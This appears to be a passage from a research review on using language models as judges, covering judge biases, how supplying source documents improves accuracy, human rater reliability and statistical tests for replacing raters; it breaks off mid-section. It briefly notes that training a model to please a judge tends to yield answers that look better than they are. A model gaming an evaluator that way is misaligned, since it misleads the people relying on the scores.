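A correlation between answer length and verdicts is weak evidence of bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that verbosity still biased all five of the 2026 judges, as did changes in emotional tone and appeals to authority. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias, because a padded answer is just as long in either position.

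Preference for a judge's own answers is the hardest of these biases to measure. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers had too little data to conclude that judges preferred their own answers. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a test has to separate bias from quality.

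*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken this bias, and hiding the models' names made little difference. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer.

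Using a judge that isn't among the systems under test, as Arnal and colleagues did, may not be enough to prevent favouritism. Judges in the medical study ranked answers from their own model family about as favourably as their own, although the family figure included their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even models made by other companies.

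### What a judge has to be shown

Even a judge with none of these biases can lack the information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When also given the passages, it found a price per square foot in one of them.

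They tested this on seven public datasets by giving the same judge the same prompt with and without the material that the output was supposed to follow. In one test, three judges classified each of 1,100 claims as supported or unsupported. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.5) rose from 0.57–0.59 without the source document to 0.78–0.80 with it. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, didn't make up for the missing document.

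Many teams already have reference answers, and it is tempting to give the judge one of those instead of the source. Whether this works depends on how many good answers there are:

| What the judge sees besides the output | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| The source | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| A reference answer | 0.55 | 0.92 |
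| Both | 0.62 | 0.90 |

A factual question has one correct answer, so the judge only has to check whether the output matches it, but a news article has many good summaries. If the output includes a true detail that the reference summary leaves out, the judge tends to mark it as an error. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when given only the article, and 70% when also given the reference summary. This result on summaries comes from one dataset and one judge model, but it held up in two repeat runs, and the explanation is plausible.

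Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 grades mathematics better with a reference solution. They had it compare pairs of answers to ten questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. The number fell to six when it had to reason step by step first, and to three when it was given a reference solution. In at least one case GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself but was misled by the answers it was grading.

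The judge doesn't need the whole source. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak gave it only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Making the judge cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Giving it a document that belonged to a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9. With long documents, access to the source barely helped, raising accuracy on one set of summaries only from 0.69 to 0.70.

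Missing information does the most damage when a system acts on what the judge reports. In one experiment, two models had written 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, and the responses met 84% of those requirements. The models then revised their work:

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| A judge that saw only the response | 70% |
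| No feedback, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| A judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| The program's exact list of failures | 90% |

Withholding all the instructions from the judge is an extreme case. In a more realistic run, the judge received the user's request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. Even the judge given everything did hardly better than a plain instruction to revise.

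Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak recorded 83 predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, which casts some doubt on their theory of why judges fail. Their central comparison is more reliable because it uses labels that people had already given to the claims.

### Judges that look things up

Sometimes nobody can put the evidence in the prompt beforehand, because it is in a database or on a website, or because nobody knows which facts will need checking. You and colleagues describe a judge with tools as a loop:

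aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is the information the judge has after t steps. Its policy π picks an action aₜ, such as a database query, and Ω returns the result oₜ. The judge adds this result to its information, and after T steps it gives the verdict ŷ. In the refund example, the judge might read the agent's claim that $80 is on its way, look for the payment record, find none and fail the reply.

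You et al. compared five judges of this broader kind, some of which used several cooperating models, on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. This is weak evidence against such judges, because the benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can pick which of two answers people would prefer, and often there is nothing to look up. You et al. want tests designed for judges that gather evidence. Until those exist, the main evidence for giving judges tools is the large effect of supplying a judge with the right document.

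### Rubrics and rating scales

A more detailed rubric can make a judge less accurate. Dev and colleagues tried three ways of producing one automatically. They had one model rewrite the rubric, had another split it into weighted sub-criteria, and used software to search for a better prompt. On responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 0.10 with the original rubric, 0.24 with sub-criteria, 0.44 with the rewritten rubric and 0.47 with the optimised prompt. On essays, the rewritten rubric and the sub-criteria made almost no difference, while the optimised prompt raised the error from 0.13 to 0.20.

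The paper concludes that simpler is better, where "simple" means giving the judge the experts' rubric in one prompt. That rubric could still be long, with 22 criteria for some biology questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against letting a model elaborate on the experts' rubric, but it doesn't show that a short rubric beats a long one.

Weaker models may need to check criteria one at a time. Doing so with the biology criteria cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.26 to 0.16 but did not reduce GPT-4.1's.

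Telling the judge what counts as an error can also help. In experiments by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, a list of requirements removed more false alarms than any other addition to the prompt, though it didn't help the judge find more errors. On another dataset, a longer list of 25 error types raised the share of errors the judge found by 8 points, but it also raised false alarms by 19 points.

Another common suggestion is to use a coarser scale, such as pass or fail instead of one to seven. But agreement often rises on a coarse scale even if nobody judges any better, because there are fewer ways to disagree. In Kumar and colleagues' empathy ratings, experts averaged an F1 score, which rewards exact matches, of 64 out of 100 on three-point scales and only 32 on seven-point scales. Converting the longer scales to yes or no also raised F1, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff. In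 one comparison between an expert and crowdworkers, F1 ranged from 45 to 95 depending on the cutoff. Coarse scales may well make a judge more reliable, but higher agreement doesn't prove it. A fairer test would start with the decision the scores are meant to inform, then compare how often each scale leads to the correct one.

### Task features that predict agreement

In the empathy study, the best single predictor of how well the judge agreed with experts was how well the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 dimensions, the experts' kappas with each other correlated at 0.67 with the judge's kappas with the experts. Both tended to be high on dimensions where the rater could point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice.

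| Dimension | Experts with each other (median kappa) | Judge with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Stays relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Is fluent | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

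In the last row, experts agreed moderately well on dismissiveness, but the judge hardly matched them at all. This is worrying because dismissiveness is a fault that a team would particularly want to catch. The gap was starker for the chat replies that Bavaresco and colleagues tested, where kappa was 0.58 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4o. A model may therefore judge a task poorly even when agreement among experts shows that the task is clear enough to judge.

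Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak found that seeing the source helped a judge more when more of the evidence for an error lay outside the output. They sorted 49 types of error on this basis before scoring their judges, and the correlation with the judge's gain was 0.65. For errors visible in the text itself, such as some language mistakes, the source did not help and sometimes distracted the judge.

Model judges are less reliable when two answers are close in quality or when the worse one looks good. GPT-4o's agreement with experts on instruction following fell from a kappa of 0.84 to 0.58 when the worse answer had been made to look attractive. Training a model to score well with a judge is likely to produce more answers that look better than they are.

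A model judge will probably do well at checking whether the shop's reply tells the customer when to expect the money. It will need the returns policy to check whether the explanation is right. It is a poor choice for deciding which of two courteous replies is slightly warmer. The shop also shouldn't rely on it to detect polite replies that brush the customer off until people have checked its verdicts on such replies.

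## How reliable are human raters, and does it matter who they are?

People agree far more on some rating tasks than on others, even though evaluators often call human ratings the gold standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares people's labels for 100 texts from each of 14 earlier studies. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning. It averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with the most agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. Evaluators can at least take low agreement as a warning, but raters who agree well with each other can also be a poor standard.

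### Two panels that rated the same summaries

SummEval is a public set of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The dataset's creators found almost no correlation between the two groups' scores and used only the experts'.

Narayanan examined what this split does to the measured quality of a model judge. Six versions of one model, Qwen2.5, scored all the summaries. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the largest has 32 billion. These are the correlations for the largest:

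| | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge with the crowd's average | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts' average with the crowd's average | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The average correlation between the model judges and the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judges' did, so a weak judge can't explain the low correlation with the crowd. A team with only the crowd's ratings would have rejected a judge that it might have kept if it had used the experts' ratings.

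Random noise in the crowd's scores can't explain the gap either. If R is the expected correlation between the average scores of two similar panels, noise alone limits a judge's correlation with a panel to √R. For the five crowdworkers, R is about 0.83, so the limit is about 0.91, but the judge's correlation was only 0.04.

Raters who agree closely are responding to the same thing, but it may not be what the evaluator asked about. Five people who scored the shop's refund replies by friendliness would agree well, but their scores wouldn't show whether the refunds followed the policy.

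Narayanan measured how much of the variation in scores was associated with which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce. The crowd did give some articles somewhat higher scores, whichever system summarised them. A team can run this check on a single panel before using its scores to rank systems. Passing doesn't prove that the panel is sound, because these systems' summaries differed so much in length that raters who scored only length would also pass.

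The article being summarized accounts for only 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on is unexplained. A similar pattern would appear if ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article. Narayanan's checks on the data could not have detected such a mix-up, though there is no direct evidence of one.

The experts also followed a different procedure, rating in two rounds and seeing each other's first scores in the second. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, whom the dataset's creators had screened and paid an average of $12 an hour, scored once without seeing anyone else's ratings. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from that of procedure, and it doesn't prove that the experts were right. It also covers only one dataset,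 one family of judges and one prompt template.

### Professionals and crowdworkers in translation

Research on translation gives better evidence that the choice of rater matters. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators reassess entries from a 2020 translation contest. The translators marked up to five errors per passage. A translation usually lost five points for a major error and one point for a minor one.

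For Chinese to English, the contest's crowdworkers ranked a human translation last of nine entries. The professionals, who didn't know which entries were human, ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation. The two rankings were negatively correlated. Several automatic metrics matched the professionals' ranking better than the crowdworkers' ranking did.

The contest's crowdworkers had compared each entry with a reference translation, while the professionals read the Chinese source. To test the raters separately from the method, Freitag and colleagues had other crowdworkers and professionals rate translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowdworkers ranked the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked them first and second, and their overall ranking mostly matched the one from the detailed error marking. For ranking systems, expertise seems to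 have mattered more than detailed error marking.

Each passage got three professional ratings but only one from a crowdworker, so noise explains part of the difference. Freitag and colleagues also suspect that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. For English to German, crowdworkers using the shared scale ranked a freely paraphrased human translation below two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above all the machine translations.

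### Careless raters

How to handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which hides the true label, from signal, which arises when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Carelessness causes noise, and removing it can raise agreement substantially.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, but 62 failed an attention check that told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Excluding them raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. The screening task paid only about $2 an hour, so the failure rate may be lower where pay is better.

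Repeated items can also expose a careless rater. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of novelty in mathematical proofs, showed raters each of 12 pairs three times. One rater spent about seven seconds on material meant to take 90 to 120, and gave the same answer all three times for only four pairs. Random clicking would produce about three such pairs, while the other raters had nine to eleven. The researchers devised this test after seeing the results, which makes it less convincing than a rule set in advance.

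A newer problem is that a crowdworker may ask a language model for the answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers. Of those, 44 had seen responses they believed a model had written, and about 31 of the 44 had taken precautions such as warnings or attention checks. The survey doesn't cover simple ratings, where a model's involvement would be harder to spot. If raters did use a model, checking a model judge against a calibration set of their ratings could mean comparing it with another model.

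Strict filters also risk removing sincere raters who give unusual answers. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of harmful images, the researchers flagged people who had chosen "Not harmful" more than 35 times, then read each person's submissions, including any comments, before deciding whether to discard the ratings.

### Raters who lack the knowledge

A careful rater can still miss an error. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an 11-language project in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. It also cites a recommendation to use experts to judge whether a summary is useful or repetitive, and crowdworkers to judge other qualities.

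Raters may need to know the specific topic as well as the wider field. For *ReviewScore* (2025), people with machine-learning experience judged whether points in reviews of research papers rested on a misunderstanding. Their alpha was 0.49, and most disagreements came from raters who knew little about the paper's particular topic. The shop has the same problem if it asks an experienced support worker from another company to check replies against its returns policy.

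Even specialists don't know enough to answer some questions reliably. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five AI researchers predicted which of two research ideas would work better. On average, each researcher matched the group's majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had guessed at random. The best researchers on each topic, picked after the results were known, were right only 60% of the time, while a language model system was right 64% of the time.

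### Experts who judge differently

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater were careful and well informed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large sets of paired chatbot answers in which several people rated each pair. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in one set and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody had a strong preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why.

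| Possible cause of the disagreement | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Layout of the answer | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Raters' disagreement over a pair of answers could have several causes. One user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers ran to 356 and 53 words. People can reasonably prefer either. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and a difference in length doesn't prove that any rater chose based on length.

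Differences of opinion between raters are also not always stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

Expert reviewers of research often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent some of its 2021 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other, compared with 49.5% in a smaller experiment in 2014. *APRES* (2026) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of all the papers they both reviewed, and so agreed on 77%. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree on 65%, so the kappa is only about 0.35.

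Individual reviewers' scores are no more consistent. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) found an alpha of 0.34 at ICLR, another AI conference, and 0.24 at NeurIPS. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), experts scored the novelty of 98 research ideas from 1 to 10. Two experts gave the same score 20% of the time and came within a point of each other 49% of the time.

Hurried reading or unfamiliar topics could explain some of this. Reviewers also notice different problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and found that one human reviewer raised only about a quarter of another's points.

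More rater training won't settle whether a customer should get a short reply or a detailed one. The shop has to decide which it wants or record both preferences, since averaging them would hide the disagreement. But recording both makes a model judge harder to validate.

### Improving human ratings

Training and screening raters helps, but raters who agree with each other can still be wrong. Zhang, Mille and colleagues taught workers the criteria with examples, tested them on three summaries and gave the best 26 a longer task, which 12 finished. The two workers who agreed most had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.27 among three researchers on the same task. Yet the workers matched expert judgments less well than the team had hoped.

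Raters tend to agree more when they use specific criteria than when they give general impressions. In Arnal and colleagues' study of business decisions, the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.52 when they marked items on a checklist and 0.29 when they used a general rubric. Marking individual errors, as Freitag's translators did, also makes raters justify a low score. But it takes longer, and *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) reserved this method for its main results and used simple scores for smaller tests.

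Raters who choose between two outputs don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. Pairwise choice also cancels out differences in harshness, because a harsh rater is harsh on both outputs. These differences can be large. Among Freitag's Chinese–English translators, the harshest gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient 29% fewer. Having the same person score every system's version of a passage, as Freitag and colleagues recommend, also cancels them out. Pairwise choice doesn't necessarily increase agreement, however. In the two sets of chatbot answers, weighted kappa was 0.27 where people compared answers directly and 0.39 where they scored each answer separately. The raters and questions differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

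Using several raters per item reduces noise by a predictable amount. If single ratings have reliability R₁, the average of k raters has reliability

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

For the relevance of the SummEval summaries, the reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.45. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of three experts raises it to 0.71, while five would raise it to 0.80 and ten to 0.89. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so adding raters doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

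To rank systems, it may be better to use the extra ratings on more items. With a fixed total of 900 ratings, Freitag and colleagues ranked systems more accurately by taking only three consecutive sentences from each document and covering more documents.

### The price and supply of experts

| Study | Work | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Mille and colleagues | Finding 12 qualified crowdworkers among 200 | $514, or about $43 each |
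| Kim and colleagues | Judging 2,960 criticisms of research papers | 469 hours, or about 10 minutes per criticism |
| Freitag and colleagues | Ranking translation systems reliably | 951 ratings per system for English–German, 3,720 for Chinese–English |
| Arnal and colleagues | Grading six long business answers to one question | About 5 hours per expert |

Arnal and colleagues used two experts for each of 413 questions, which took more than 4,000 hours. Their analysis suggests that 150 questions would have been enough to rank the six models and would have taken about 1,500 hours. A pilot can help a team estimate how many questions it needs before it commits to a full evaluation.

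Besides money, the need to protect trust can limit what teams collect from experts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe the 12 weeks one of them spent in a university team whose three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers wanted to record real sessions with the university's teaching advisers as examples of good advice, but gave up because recording might have damaged the trust those sessions depend on. Instead, 18 paid experts typed replies to a simulated lecturer, producing more than 130 dialogues. The questions became repetitive, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time. Advisers said that lecturers sometimes come to them in a vulnerable position, with their careers at risk, and the simulated dialogues probably captured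 little of that.

The developers then drafted a rubric and revised it in three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts couldn't see how a change in wording altered the model judge's scores, and they mostly made small edits. When the developers asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations with the rubric, the work proved too tedious because the experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason.

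The developers and a model judge took over the rating. The developers adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, so people without teaching expertise helped to set its standard. They also gave less importance to a criterion if most scores on it were perfect, because it didn't separate the two models they were comparing. That makes sense for choosing a model, but a later version could fail a criterion that both models had met. The study shows how the experts' limited time affected which conversations the team collected, who rated them and which criteria counted. It followed a single team and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the evaluation became less accurate.

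Researchers can also lose access to their experts. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding newer models to their benchmark will become harder as they lose touch with the people who graded the first six. The experts' checklists can still be used on a new model's answers, but their rankings cover only the original six models and can't be used to place a seventh.

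## How can one test whether a model judge may replace human raters?

Many researchers use a model judge without checking it against people. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, 679 text-generation papers used a model judge, but only 254 of them (37%) compared its verdicts with human ratings. Another 179 reported both kinds of rating without comparing them, although in about three-quarters of these, people and the judge had scored at least one of the same qualities. Researchers who did compare them mostly looked at overall quality or correctness. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation between judges and people was about 0.4 or lower.

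### What a single agreement figure hides

A judge's average agreement with human raters can hide poor agreement on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An average can also hide differences between tasks. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.30 with three human raters, but the correlation was 0.58 on an image-generation task and only 0.17 and 0.16 on the other two.

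A single figure also mixes outputs people agree on with outputs they don't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing changes to their code. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4. On nearly half the messages, their scores were spread over two points or more, and alpha for those messages was only 0.24 to 0.40.

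The method of comparison can by itself make judges seem to outperform people on such contested outputs. As in the empathy study, researchers usually compare the judge with the median human rating but people only with each other, which favours the judge. They also select the contested outputs because these same people disagreed about them, which makes the people look worse but doesn't affect the judge. When He and colleagues put a human rater of code summaries in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage. When they instead compared each person with the median of the others, the best judge from each of three earlier studies did worse overall than a human rater, and three newer models did not consistently improve on those judges.

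The choice of sample can also overstate how well a judge agrees with people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people rate 300 responses chosen to cover a wide range of judge scores. For guardedness, one of the traits, human and judge scores correlated at 0.78 on this subset, compared with 0.63 when the judge's scores came from all 2,500 responses. Agreement is easier when replies vary widely, because few raters confuse a terrible reply with an excellent one. If the shop tested its judge on only very good and very bad replies, it would learn little about how well the judge rates ordinary ones.

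Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. In the shop's calibration set of 100 replies, kappa was 0.50, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.72. The judge's specificity was 60%, but with only 20 bad replies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. *ProactBench* (2026) has about four human-rated outputs for each combination of model and type of test case, which it acknowledges is too few to estimate kappa for each model. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users on medical questions, calculated in advance how many outputs it needed to show a kappa above 0.60. Two people then labelled 480 responses, and kappa was 0.87.

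Even high agreement doesn't show that the judge scores outputs for the same reasons as people. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, look for the causes of conflicting scores by comparing the explanations that human and model raters write. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that agreement partly depends on whether the judge has access to the raters' unwritten conventions. People who grade essays by language learners may compare each essay with other learners' work, while a judge applies the rubric literally. Where a grade seemed to depend on such conventions, all the language models tested erred in the same direction, though shared training or a tendency to avoid top marks could also explain this. A judge that matches people for different reasons may stop matching them when the outputs change.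 For example, a judge that rewards length will agree with people only while longer replies are also better.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures also come with no natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid having to choose one by asking whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. At least three people rate a random sample of outputs, and the judge rates the same sample. The test then has five steps:

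1. Leave out one person. For each output, measure how well that person's rating matches the others' ratings, and how well the judge's does. For categories, the measure is the share of the others who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from the others' scores.
2. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of outputs on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρʰ, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
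3. Allow the judge a margin ε for being cheaper, and test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for making several comparisons.
5. Divide the judge's wins by the number of people. The judge passes if this winning rate, ω, is at least 0.5.

Step 3 uses a paired t-test:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρʰ − ρᶠ, n is the number of outputs and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single outputs. The judge wins if t is far enough below zero.

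Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 against experts, 0.15 against skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 against crowdworkers. The margin is larger for experts because they cost more and their ratings are more reliable. The test needs at least 30 outputs. Between 50 and 100 are usually enough at a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 at a margin of 0.1.

Suppose three experienced members of the shop's staff, Ana, Ben and Cara, each pass or fail 100 replies. With three people and two possible verdicts, the arithmetic is simple. The judge does better than Ana on a reply only if she disagrees with both colleagues and the judge sides with them. It does worse only if all three people agree and the judge contradicts them. Every other case is a tie. These are invented results with a margin of 0.2:

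| Person left out | Judge does better | Judge does worse | ρᶠ | ρʰ | t | p-value | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −3.26 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.94 | −2.71 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Cara | 0 | 14 | 0.86 | 1.00 | −1.72 | 0.044 | No |

The p-value for Cara would count as a win for the judge in a single test at the usual 0.05 level. With three comparisons, the correction lowers the limits to 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the smallest, middle and largest p-values, so the judge wins only against Ana and Ben. The winning rate is 2/3, so the judge passes.

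The result depends heavily on the margin and the sample. The same judge would win against nobody at a margin of 0.1, or at a margin of 0.2 if the staff had rated only 50 replies and the proportions had stayed the same. A failure may therefore mean only that the sample was too small. This judge passed even though it contradicted all three people on 14 of 100 replies. A pass also shows only that the judge is an acceptable substitute for one rater. If the shop has been using the majority verdict of three people, the judge may still be worse.

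### Results of the test

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Only four of the models could handle the two datasets with images. These results are for prompts without examples:

| What the raters did | Raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Compared chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
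| Scored summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Answered yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Scored the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Scored features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Identified how two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Identified sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
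| Identified the star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Described abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

The models did worst against experts, passing in two of 18 attempts, even though the margin was largest there. The tasks also differed, so the experts' skill may not fully explain the result. Putting four rated examples in the prompt helped two models pass on SummEval. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had agreed well with experts. But most outputs in that dataset had only two human ratings, so leaving one person out left only one other to compare with. Calderon and colleagues consider two raters too few.

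Results also varied between criteria. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour but struggled with shape. On SummEval, the small model Mistral passed for factual consistency although its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' across the dataset. The experts had given 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also answered 5 most of the time. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each criterion separately and giving rare grades more weight when one grade dominates.

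The choice of raters matters as much as the choice of judge. Weak raters are easy to match, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the raters are and how well they agree with each other. A judge could do well against one panel and fail against another, as Narayanan's judge did with experts and crowdworkers. A team with only one expert can use a variant of the test that compares how well the judge and some cheaper raters match that expert, though beating the cheaper raters proves little if they are poor.

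The original test works badly when each person rates only a few outputs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version for that situation. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of these samples,

R(mixed) − R(human) + 0.1 × (1 − R(human)) > 0

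where R is alpha. If people's alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement may fall slightly but not much. In simulations with known correct answers, 100 outputs were enough to accept 88% of the judges that were better than the human raters, while fewer than 5% of the worse ones passed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 mostly newer models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The test is therefore still necessary, even for better models. On one dataset, the human raters' alpha was 0.90, and replacing one rating with a judge's lowered it to 0.61 or less.

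One image dataset came with correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but neither version of the test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the human raters. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their version when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because even random verdicts can pass when agreement is very low.

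### When several ratings are defensible

A judge scores well on both tests by matching what most raters say, which is less useful when more than one rating is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this situation rating indeterminacy. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible still has to pick one, and people and model judges may choose differently.

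Suppose the shop asks many people, and two judges many times over, whether one brisk but helpful reply is considerate. The invented table shows which answers they find defensible and how often they say "yes" when they have to choose:

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | Say "yes" if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Judge 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

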